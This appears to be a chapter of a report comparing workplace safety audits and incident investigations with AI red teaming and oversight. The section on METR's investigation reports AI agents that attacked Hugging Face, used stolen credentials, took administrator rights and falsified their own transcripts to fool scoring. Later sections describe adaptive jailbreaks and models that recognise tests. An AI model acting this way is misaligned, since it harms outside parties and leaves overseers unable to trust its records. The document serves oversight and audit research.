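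The decision not to stop the test on 27 June does not clearly fit any of these categories. Ezell and colleagues draw on HFACS, an aviation scheme that does include levels for poor supervision and organizational influences. A company that adopts their framework should add both. Otherwise, its investigators could document the agents' mistakes thoroughly but omit those made by managers.

Investigators also need evidence for each possible cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request. The logs should include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Public incident databases usually lack this material because companies consider it sensitive.

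### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior. The table compares the terms of their examination with the powers US law gives the CSB, which investigated the Texas City explosion.

| | METR at OpenAI | CSB after a serious chemical accident |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | At OpenAI's invitation | By legal right |
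| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | The board chooses |
| Evidence | Data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine researchers | Site inspections, company records, and subpoenas for documents and testimony |
| Time | Six days on site; report six weeks after the attack | No fixed limit; two years for Texas City |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The board publishes its own findings but protects trade secrets |

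METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The investigators also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during editing. They stand by their conclusions. The CSB doesn't face this pressure because it doesn't need a company's invitation to investigate.

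In some ways METR's access was very good. It received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which is more than any chemical plant can provide about its equipment. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader rule. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

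METR could not question the persistent model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. As a result, METR can explain in detail what the agents did and why they joined in, but not why people let the test continue. The only account of that comes from OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says that a separate review of its procedures is continuing.

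The Decoder reports that METR has called for developers to track incidents routinely and to let outsiders lead or review investigations into the root causes. METR had earlier proposed that investigators examine whether the behavior is part of a pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behavior. The seven questions at OpenAI covered none of these.

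A public investigator with the CSB's powers could ask such questions without a company's permission. It would need to work faster than the CSB did at Texas City, since a developer might replace a model several times in the two years that investigation took. It would also need its own technical staff and enough computing power to process millions of pages of transcripts.

### Records that the agents could change

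People sometimes falsify safety records, and investigators know to look for this. They don't expect it of a pump or a press. A machine can give a false reading, as the level indicator at Texas City did, but it does not alter the record of its own failure.

Some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports more than 96 affected transcripts, or over 7% of those examined. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents mainly aimed to fool the automated scoring system and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

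More successful tampering would be harder to find. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it couldn't rule out that agents had edited some transcripts afterward. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy that METR studied, agents had also gained administrator rights on the system that held the message board. METR thinks it unlikely that they had materially changed the board before it was copied, but it can't be certain.

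The investigators relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that took part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Having a different developer's model read the same transcripts independently would be a useful check.

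A company can protect its logs by sending each entry, as the agent acts, to a system the agent can't reach. The entries should come from the computers that carry out the commands, so that investigators can compare them with the transcript. Records from outside the company are also valuable. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and its evidence included the address of OpenAI's package server. The match, which didn't depend on the agents' transcripts, helped establish that both companies were investigating the same attack.

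## Audit cycles and certification

Audits happen on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas METR examined OpenAI's agents because they had already attacked somebody. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an audit as a systematic, independent review of whether an organization conforms to "prescribed standards of care". Its guidelines treat dealing with the findings as part of the audit system.

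### Internal audits, management reviews and certificates

ISO 45001 requires internal audits at planned intervals but lets the employer choose the intervals. A workshop might audit its machine guards every three months and its office once a year, because the guards matter more and an earlier audit found one missing. Employees can be auditors but should not audit their own work, so a firm of ten people may need to trade auditors with a neighboring business.

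*Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety*, an open textbook, presents the audit program as its own plan-do-check-act cycle. If two years of audits at a workshop have found nothing wrong, somebody should check whether the auditors are looking in the right places.

The management review deals with problems that an auditor can only report. An auditor may find that a third of the guard checks are late but usually can't hire another supervisor, whereas top managers can. The standard also requires managers to consider whether they carried out the decisions from their previous review. In a red teaming program, managers would look at overdue findings, accepted risks and team size, then record who will do what about them.

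ISO writes the standards but doesn't certify anybody, so an employer that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks that the certifiers are competent. The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the employer is ready. In the second, the auditor visits to interview people, watch work and sample records. The employer must correct any major nonconformity, which is a failure serious enough to cast doubt on the whole system, before getting the certificate.

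The certificate lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a year and does a full audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance visits are shorter than the first audit, and each covers only part of the system. A workshop certified in March 2026 would have its first surveillance visit by March 2027, another in 2028, and a full audit by March 2029.

The employer chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier has a commercial reason not to be too strict. The employer also proposes the scope of the certificate, which may cover a single site or product. Customers should check that scope before relying on the certificate.

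### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask whether a procedure exists, whether people follow it, and whether it works. The answers need different evidence.

| Question | Evidence for the press guard | Evidence for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure exist? | A written rule requires weekly guard checks | A policy requires a retest of every fix, by someone who didn't build it |
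| Do people follow it? | Check sheets match the supervisor's shifts, and operators describe the same checks | Logs show the date, version and tester for each retest |
| Does it work? | The auditor opens the guard and the belt stops | New attacks fail on the version that customers use |

A procedure can pass on the first two questions and fail on the third. After the workshop fits the heavier flywheel, the supervisor could still check the guard and sign the sheet every week. If the sheet covers only whether the switch cuts the power, these checks would not reveal that the belt keeps moving for several seconds afterward.

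Auditors of management systems spend most of their time on the first two questions. ISO 45001 requires employers to evaluate their own safety performance, but auditors usually check only that they do so.

The Baker Panel found that, before the Texas City explosion, BP's process safety audits focused mainly on legal compliance and on whether the required systems were in place. BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems were making its refineries safer. The panel also found that BP sometimes failed to follow up on problems its own auditors had identified.

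### Whether certification makes workplaces safer

The best evidence in favor of certification comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined 1995 to 2016 records of certification to OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, with government injury data for individual workplaces. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

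The researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose average annual injuries fall from 10 to 7.2 at the certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches. Judging by the matches, injuries at the certified workplaces would have fallen to 9 anyway, so only the further fall from 9 to 7.2, which is 20%, is attributed to certification.

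Certified workplaces also had fewer injuries than comparable ones before certification, and the 20% reduction is in addition to this selection effect. A buyer who compared certified and uncertified suppliers would see both effects together and could easily give the certificate too much credit. That may not matter to the buyer, because a certificate can help identify a safer supplier even if certification did nothing to make that supplier safer. A manager deciding whether to pay for certification needs the 20% figure because it excludes the selection effect.

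Matching removes only the differences that appear in the data. If a company hires a safety director who improves the machines and also applies for a certificate, the estimated effect of certification may include the director's improvements. The injury data come from employers' own logs, which can omit many injuries, as the study of construction contractors in the section on near misses found. Certification could lead employers to record injuries more carefully, which would hide some of the improvement in safety, or to omit more of them to look good, which would exaggerate it.

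BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* says the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit. BSI, which sells certification, reports that the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces. That is enough to make a modest average benefit plausible, but not to prove it conclusively for every industry and country.

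*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found a much weaker relationship in Spain, using a government survey of 5,147 companies, of which 1,898 had certificates. The certified companies averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at the others. Certification was still associated with slightly fewer minor accidents after the researchers accounted for industry and company size, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation. The difference in serious accidents was not statistically significant.

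The higher average death rate in certified companies (0.59 per 1,000 employees, against 0.05 in the others) is weak evidence that certification increases deaths. The figures are averages of company rates in which every company counts equally, so one death in a company of two people enters the average as 500 per 1,000. A single death like that among the 1,898 certified companies would account for 0.26 of the 0.59. Certified companies were also larger in most industries, and a larger company is more likely to have at least one death.

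Selection in Spain seemed to be the opposite of selection in the United States. About 45% of building companies and 42% of metal companies had certificates, compared with 29% of organizations in public administration and education, where accidents are rarer. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that companies in dangerous industries seek certificates partly to protect their reputations. The two findings are compatible, because dangerous industries may get certified more often while the safer workplaces within each industry are more likely to apply. The Spanish study looked at companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether they improved after certification.

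Evidence on ISO 45001 itself is scarcer. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, compared matched pairs of certified and uncertified workplaces in a 2021 Korean survey. The certified workplaces had internal conditions more favorable to safety, but their numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly from those of the uncertified workplaces. Joo and Baek note that the standard was still new in Korea and that certification doesn't require any particular safety result. Their data have the same limitation as the Spanish survey, and they call for a study that follows workplaces over time.

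Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, followed only six Iranian workplaces, three of them certified, which together recorded 998 injuries between 1999 and 2009. Injuries fell significantly after certification at only one of the three, from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees a year to 4.9. Even there, the rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, the year before certification.

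The study found no overall effect, but it could easily have missed one as large as the American estimate. The second certified company averaged between eight and nine injuries a year, so a 20% reduction would have prevented fewer than two a year. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some injuries went unrecorded, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

Reviews of the research have been cautious for almost 20 years. *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) found 13 studies that met its quality criteria, only one of them of high quality. The results were generally positive and none showed harm, but the reviewers could not recommend for or against these systems because the studies were few, mostly weak, and covered systems that differed too much for the results to be combined. The Institute for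 Work & Health's plain-language summary, *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), stresses that the lack of a recommendation reflects a lack of research, not evidence that the systems don't work. The search ended in July 2004, so the review doesn't cover ISO 45001.

Later research has not settled the question. *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* (2024) cites 12 works that found better safety under the two international standards and 10 that found the standards did not guarantee it. Such a count gives a study of six companies as much weight as one of several hundred. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) draws on 53 earlier reviews to cover a much wider range of safety measures. It concludes that many measures work, but that weak methods and reporting often limit the studies, and few studies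 show how or why a measure improves safety.

The American study deserves the most weight because it followed a fairly large group of workplaces and compared their trends with those of similar ones. Certification seems to reduce ordinary injuries modestly on average, but the effect varies a lot between employers. None of these studies separates the effect of the audits from that of the guards, training and investigations that come with a management system. They also provide little evidence about rare disasters such as the explosion at Texas City.

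### How audits fail

Auditors can make mistakes, commit fraud, or go easy on a client because of money or friendship. Blewett and O'Keeffe, in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, add five ways workplace safety audits fail. The examples below apply their categories to the workshop and the shop.

- **Lack of worker participation.** The auditor interviews the workshop's manager and never hears from the operators, who take the guard off whenever the press jams.
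- **Paperwork for the sake of the audit.** The week before the visit, the supervisor fills in six months of missing check sheets.
- **Goal displacement of audit scoring.** The manager works on raising the audit score from 88 to 92, and rewriting the safety policy earns more points than fixing the press.
- **Confusion of audit criteria.** The shop thinks the auditor is checking whether its assistant is secure, but the auditor is checking whether the shop has a security policy.
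- **Lack of auditor independence and skill.** The auditor is a friend of the product manager, or has never seen a prompt injection.

Blewett and O'Keeffe argue that preparing for audits distracts organizations from making work safer and that auditing has become a ritual. They focus mainly on South Australia, where employers use audits as evidence that they control their risks.

*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports the same distraction in Australian construction, based on interviews with 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other organizations. One contractor had four or five outside auditors in 12 months. Each had a different view of what the safety system should contain, so the contractor kept rewriting it. Another interviewee complained that the safety instructions for one job ran to 32 pages, and said it was hard to remember anything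 after the first few. These are opinions, and nobody has tested how removing the paperwork would affect injuries. An AI company with several large customers could face similar demands if each sends its own security auditor.

The response to an audit may matter more than the score. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), discussed on the safety research podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions from audits and found only a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety. Hutchinson also warns that audits can "fail silently", because a clean report looks the same whether the workplace is safe or the auditor missed the danger.

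Entry EA-014, for the email assistant that could put malicious links in its summaries, illustrates the difference between changing work and changing paperwork. Suppose an auditor discovers that the retest due on 15 January never happened. The company could add a reminder to its procedure and have staff confirm that they have read it. That would close the audit finding, but nobody would know whether the link check works. The company should do the retest first, then find out why nobody noticed it was missing.

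Disasters tend to damage the reputation of audits. In *The process safety audit*, Allford recalls the explicit criticism of auditing after Texas City and after a huge fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England later in 2005. Some of this criticism relies on hindsight. Once investigators know which gauge failed, they can easily say that an auditor should have checked it, but the auditor may have had hundreds to choose from. The podcast raises a similar concern about accident reports that explain a disaster by what an audit done differently would have found.

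### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for organizations that develop or use AI, has the same requirements for internal audit, management review and corrective action as ISO 45001, the occupational health and safety standard. It also requires organizations to assess AI risks and to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. The organization must compare its own safeguards with the 38 controls listed in an annex and justify leaving out any control.

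Several of these controls are close to red teaming. The organization has to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems, monitor them in use, decide when to keep event logs, and plan how to tell users about incidents. But the standard sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require red teaming. If an organization chooses red teaming to validate a system, the auditor can check that it ran the planned tests and dealt with the results.

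Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, so the first three-year term would end in early 2028. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft have also announced certificates for AI services. Amazon's first certificate covered a short list of named cloud services, and Microsoft's early announcement concerned its Copilot assistant for office software, so neither covered everything the company does with AI.

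The auditors don't normally attack the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection in one test environment but often failed in another. A company could hold a valid certificate with either result if it had assessed the risk and followed its own process for deciding what to do. A customer who wants to know which outcome applies has to ask for the test results.

Few safety auditors or AI experts know both how to audit and how to judge an AI company's testing. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organizations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. This should make unskilled auditors less of a problem, though an audit is still not a security test.

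A separate ISO/IEC project, 42119-7, covers red teaming as part of a series on testing AI. A shared method would help an auditor tell whether a company had left out an important step. It could not guarantee a good test, because a company might follow every step with inexperienced attackers and too little time.

### Audit and review duties for AI developers

Governments have so far asked for a mixture of outside testing, self-review and publication, and only some of it is an audit.

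| Scheme | Main check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators test the most capable models, with exceptions; developers review their own safety frameworks at least yearly | Voluntary code, published in July 2025; the EU has had enforcement powers under the underlying law since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, review it yearly and describe their use of outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
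| White House Accord | Companies hire outside auditors and follow minimum standards for internal controls | Voluntary; deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The EU code helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it could weaken developers' incentive to search thoroughly.

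Under the code, the developer reviews each year whether it has followed its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. These correspond roughly to the second and third questions in the auditor's table. Because the developer does the review itself, the process is closer to an internal audit than to a certifier's visit.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the bill in September 2025. The law requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Without required audits, the state may depend on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a developer has broken its own rules.

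The White House Accord comes closest to an audit requirement, although it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

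The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards they will be audited against are due. This risks the confusion over criteria that Blewett and O'Keeffe describe. A company could reduce the problem by hiring an auditor on time but agreeing on the detailed scope in February. The contract should also allow for technical testing, since an accounting firm and a security laboratory would be good at answering different questions.

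### A yearly audit and eight models

Anthropic released at least eight Claude models in the year to early December 2026, including those with restricted access: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That is an average of one every six and a half weeks. A certifier who visits once a year and closely examines the latest model would learn little about the other seven, and customers might be using a newer model before the certifier finishes the report.

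Counting models also misses other important changes. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August without replacing the model, and a new tool or data source can matter as much as a new model. Under management of change, each of these changes should trigger a retest, so the company will create far more evidence in a year than an auditor could read.

Auditing only a sample of releases is risky when a company has few of them. Suppose a company skipped the required retest for two of its eight released models. An auditor who picks two models at random has a 54% chance of missing both failures, and one who picks four still has a 21% chance. It makes more sense to check all eight for a completed retest, which takes only a few minutes each if the records are in order, and then study one or two in depth.

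More frequent audits would help only up to a point. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the company resumed its cybersecurity tests, and even a monthly audit could easily have missed the break-in. Live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a test are better protection against sudden failures. An audit is more useful for finding out whether the monitoring works, whether anybody reads the alerts, and whether the person who can stop a test has ever done so.

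Before each release, a company could have someone outside the product team confirm that the required tests were complete and sign a short record listing the version, the tests, the open findings and the manager who accepted them. The yearly auditor would compare these records with the company's releases and could easily spot a model whose record was missing or signed after launch.

### What an auditor can check

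Fixes and retests are the most promising place to start, because they leave evidence that an auditor can verify without being a skilled attacker. Suppose a red team's register lists 120 closed findings, 12 of which were never retested. An auditor who examines 20 closed findings at random has about a 10% chance of missing all 12. Doubling the sample to 40 reduces this to less than 1%. The auditor should check every severe finding rather than sampling them.

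For each finding, the auditor would look for the original attack, the change the company made, the retest result, the version tested and the name of an independent tester. Dates in the register should match the logs of the system that ran the test, since anyone can enter a date by hand. If the company lowered a finding's rating shortly before its deadline, the auditor should ask who approved this and what new evidence they had.

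An audit that starts from the register can't reveal findings that were never entered in it. To look for those, the auditor can start with the testers' notes, the logs of automated attacks and customers' complaints, and check whether each finding has a register entry. If 4 of 20 weaknesses in the testers' notes have no entry, a high rate of on-time fixes in the register is weak evidence that the program fixes what it finds. The auditor can also interview testers, who may say that the team stopped recording a certain kind of attack because nobody ever fixed the problem. The head of the program is unlikely to tell the auditor this.

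An audit should include a practical test of some closed findings. The auditor could choose five and have an outside red teamer replay the recorded attacks on the current version, then spend a day trying new variants. If the old attacks fail but simple rewording defeats two of the five fixes, the company's retests are probably too narrow. Five findings are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two failures are enough to justify examining the other closed findings more closely.

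The auditor's conclusion should be as specific as the evidence, as in "The company closed 48 severe findings this year, and 45 had an independent retest on the version then in use." A customer can understand this statement, and another auditor can check it. The auditor should not conclude that the company's AI is secure, because checking records cannot rule out a weakness that nobody has found. The next audit should begin with the three findings that had no independent retest, and the auditor should repeat the original attacks rather than rely on the company's note that it has dealt with them.

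## Where adaptive adversaries break the comparison

Most workplace hazards don't adapt to safeguards. Guarding the drive belt on a press, for example, makes the workshop safer without making the rest of the press more dangerous. A safety manager can therefore remove some causes of accidents and expect the others to go on causing accidents at about the same rate. But people who attack AI systems can study the safeguards and concentrate on the weaknesses that remain.

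### Ten routes to harm

Suppose a warehouse has ten equally common causes of accidents and removes nine of them. Accidents fall by 90%.

Now suppose the shop's refund assistant has ten weaknesses, any of which would let a thief get a false refund, and the shop fixes nine. A thief who doesn't know which weakness remains tries them one at a time in random order. The open one is equally likely to come anywhere from first to tenth, so the thief still gets the refund every time but needs an average of (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10, or 5.5, tries instead of one.

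With k routes open, the average number of tries is 11/(k + 1).

| Routes still open | Accidents, compared with ten open routes | Attacker's average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

Each fix prevents the same number of accidents. But after the first five fixes, the thief needs less than one extra try to succeed, and the thefts stop only with the tenth.

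The first nine fixes increased the effort an attacker needs, so a red team should measure that effort. An average of 5.5 tries is a trivial obstacle if each try takes a minute and a serious one if each takes an expert a week. The effort also depends on what the thief knows, since one who reads on a forum which weakness remains again needs only one try. The indicator proposed earlier for severe-harm routes would give this shop a score of 90%, so managers should also see how hard the last route is to find and use.

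### Risk estimates for intelligent attackers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which targets to protect. It adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method with origins in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. In a common version, analysts multiply three estimates:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

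Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that such methods suit earthquakes and reactors but can mislead badly when the danger comes from people who do their own research. (This is the same Cox who showed that risk matrices can rank hazards backward.)

Attackers may respond to the estimates. Suppose analysts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn the ranking. They avoid the top two because they expect strong defenses there, and the bottom two because those probably wouldn't work. So they choose the third, and the ranking is wrong because they read it. If they instead choose the top-ranked attack, the ranking turns out right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

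Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things the analysts don't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can use plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect strongly against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or partially against both, cutting them to 200,000.

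Even if B seems the attacker's obvious choice, the defender may not want to spend everything on B, because the attacker might first find out whether B would work and switch to A if it wouldn't. The table gives the expected deaths under these assumptions. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

| What the attacker can find out first | Protect only against B | Partly protect against both |
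|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means listing the plausible situations and choosing the defense whose worst case is least bad. In this example, that defense is partial protection against both plans. The defender doesn't need to know how likely each situation is, but if the attacker turns out to know nothing, a less cautious defense would have done better.

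They also describe the last row as the lowest-risk case, because 28% of the time the attacker would find that neither plan works and give up. This seems wrong. The attacker would succeed the other 72% of the time, whereas an attacker who could do no research would always attack B and succeed only 60% of the time.

Past success rates can mislead too. In another of their examples, the defender sees only the totals in the table below, while the attackers know how each group performed.

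| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for each group of attackers. In the totals, the defender looks about four times as vulnerable to A as to B only because the elite attackers mostly chose A. If the defender strengthens the protection against A, attackers who switch to B will roughly double their success rate. A red team could misread its totals in the same way if its experts mostly attacked through the chat window while its beginners mostly hid instructions in emails. Recording each tester's experience would help the team notice the mistake.

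Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended the use of probabilities in 2010. (He is not the Ezell who proposed the framework for investigating AI incidents.) He replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at national scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

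Ezell also pointed to a US military system for forecasting political crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system, which found that very simple models could come close to the target by relying on what happened in the previous period. Such models miss the start and end of every conflict. A red team that expects next month's attacks to resemble this month's would similarly be right most of the time but would miss new kinds of attack, which it most needs to anticipate.

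The counterexamples show that the formula can fail, but not how often. Robust optimization also requires expert judgment, since somebody has to decide which situations are plausible enough to list. A defender who lists every conceivable attack may spread the budget so thinly that it protects nothing.

Game theory goes further by modeling how an attacker would respond to each defense. GIT Sicherheit's list of papers from the debate, *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, includes "The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory".

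Suppose the shop has one employee, who can check either refunds or requests for customers' addresses each day. A thief attacks once a day. An unchecked attack costs the shop $1,000 through refunds or $500 through addresses, and a checked attack costs nothing. If the employee always checks refunds, the thief goes after addresses and the shop loses $500 a day. If the employee checks refunds on a random two-thirds of days and addresses on the rest, the shop loses an average of $333 a day whichever attack the thief chooses. No other split does better against a thief who knows the odds but not the day's choice.

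The shop can make this plan without estimating the probability of either attack, but it needs to know what the attacker wants. A vandal trying to embarrass the shop, for example, might value customers' addresses more than refunds.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

AI defenses that do very well against fixed attacks can do very badly when attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers typically test such defenses on collections of known attacks, or run general-purpose attack software with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defense and kept revising them based on the results. The attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

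Two of the defenses try to keep a model focused on the user's request. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the request after any outside material. Fixed attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A company that relies only on automated red teaming could therefore miss some weaknesses, although the tools have improved since then.

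These results don't show how hard each defense was to break, because the researchers deliberately allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They argue that a defense isn't secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for protecting state secrets, but a weaker one could be enough for a bookshop protecting the ending of a novel. The 12 defenses also didn't include CaMeL, which limits what a deceived model can do.

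According to Nasr and colleagues, the best result a defense can get from a test is that the testers "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result is stronger evidence for the defense if the testers tried hard to break it.

### Expert time to break safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the biological safeguards of two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

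The two attacks worked about equally well once the experts had them. A company that measured only the success rate of the best attack would have seen no improvement. But each of the two times comes from one team's attempt on one system, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the effort companies put into their safeguards seemed to matter much more.

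In 2026 the institute's experts took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team using an algorithm to send another, unnamed system thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

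Before releasing its next model, OpenAI ran its own, much larger automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the search used over 700,000 hours of processor time. According to the security company Penligent, the institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

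GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to be harder to break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required an attack to get past the restrictions without making the model much worse at the task. The testers could see which safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary customers can't. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, so readers can't compare this result with the institute's times.

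OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them.

Astra's scores on a fixed test are less informative. It refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had generated the prompts with software instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is better evidence of improvement.

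Hours of expert time will also become a less reliable measure as attackers' tools improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, a safeguard that once took an expert seven hours to break may take far less time, even though it hasn't changed.

### Models that recognize a test

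A factory press runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but current AI models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A red team therefore has to deal with an attacker and a model that can both adapt.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. At a high reasoning setting, expressions of awareness of being tested appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to do this work. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

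Models showed less awareness of being tested when the tests were more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The figure was 0.76% in the original work, which was not a test, so models occasionally mistake real work for a test.

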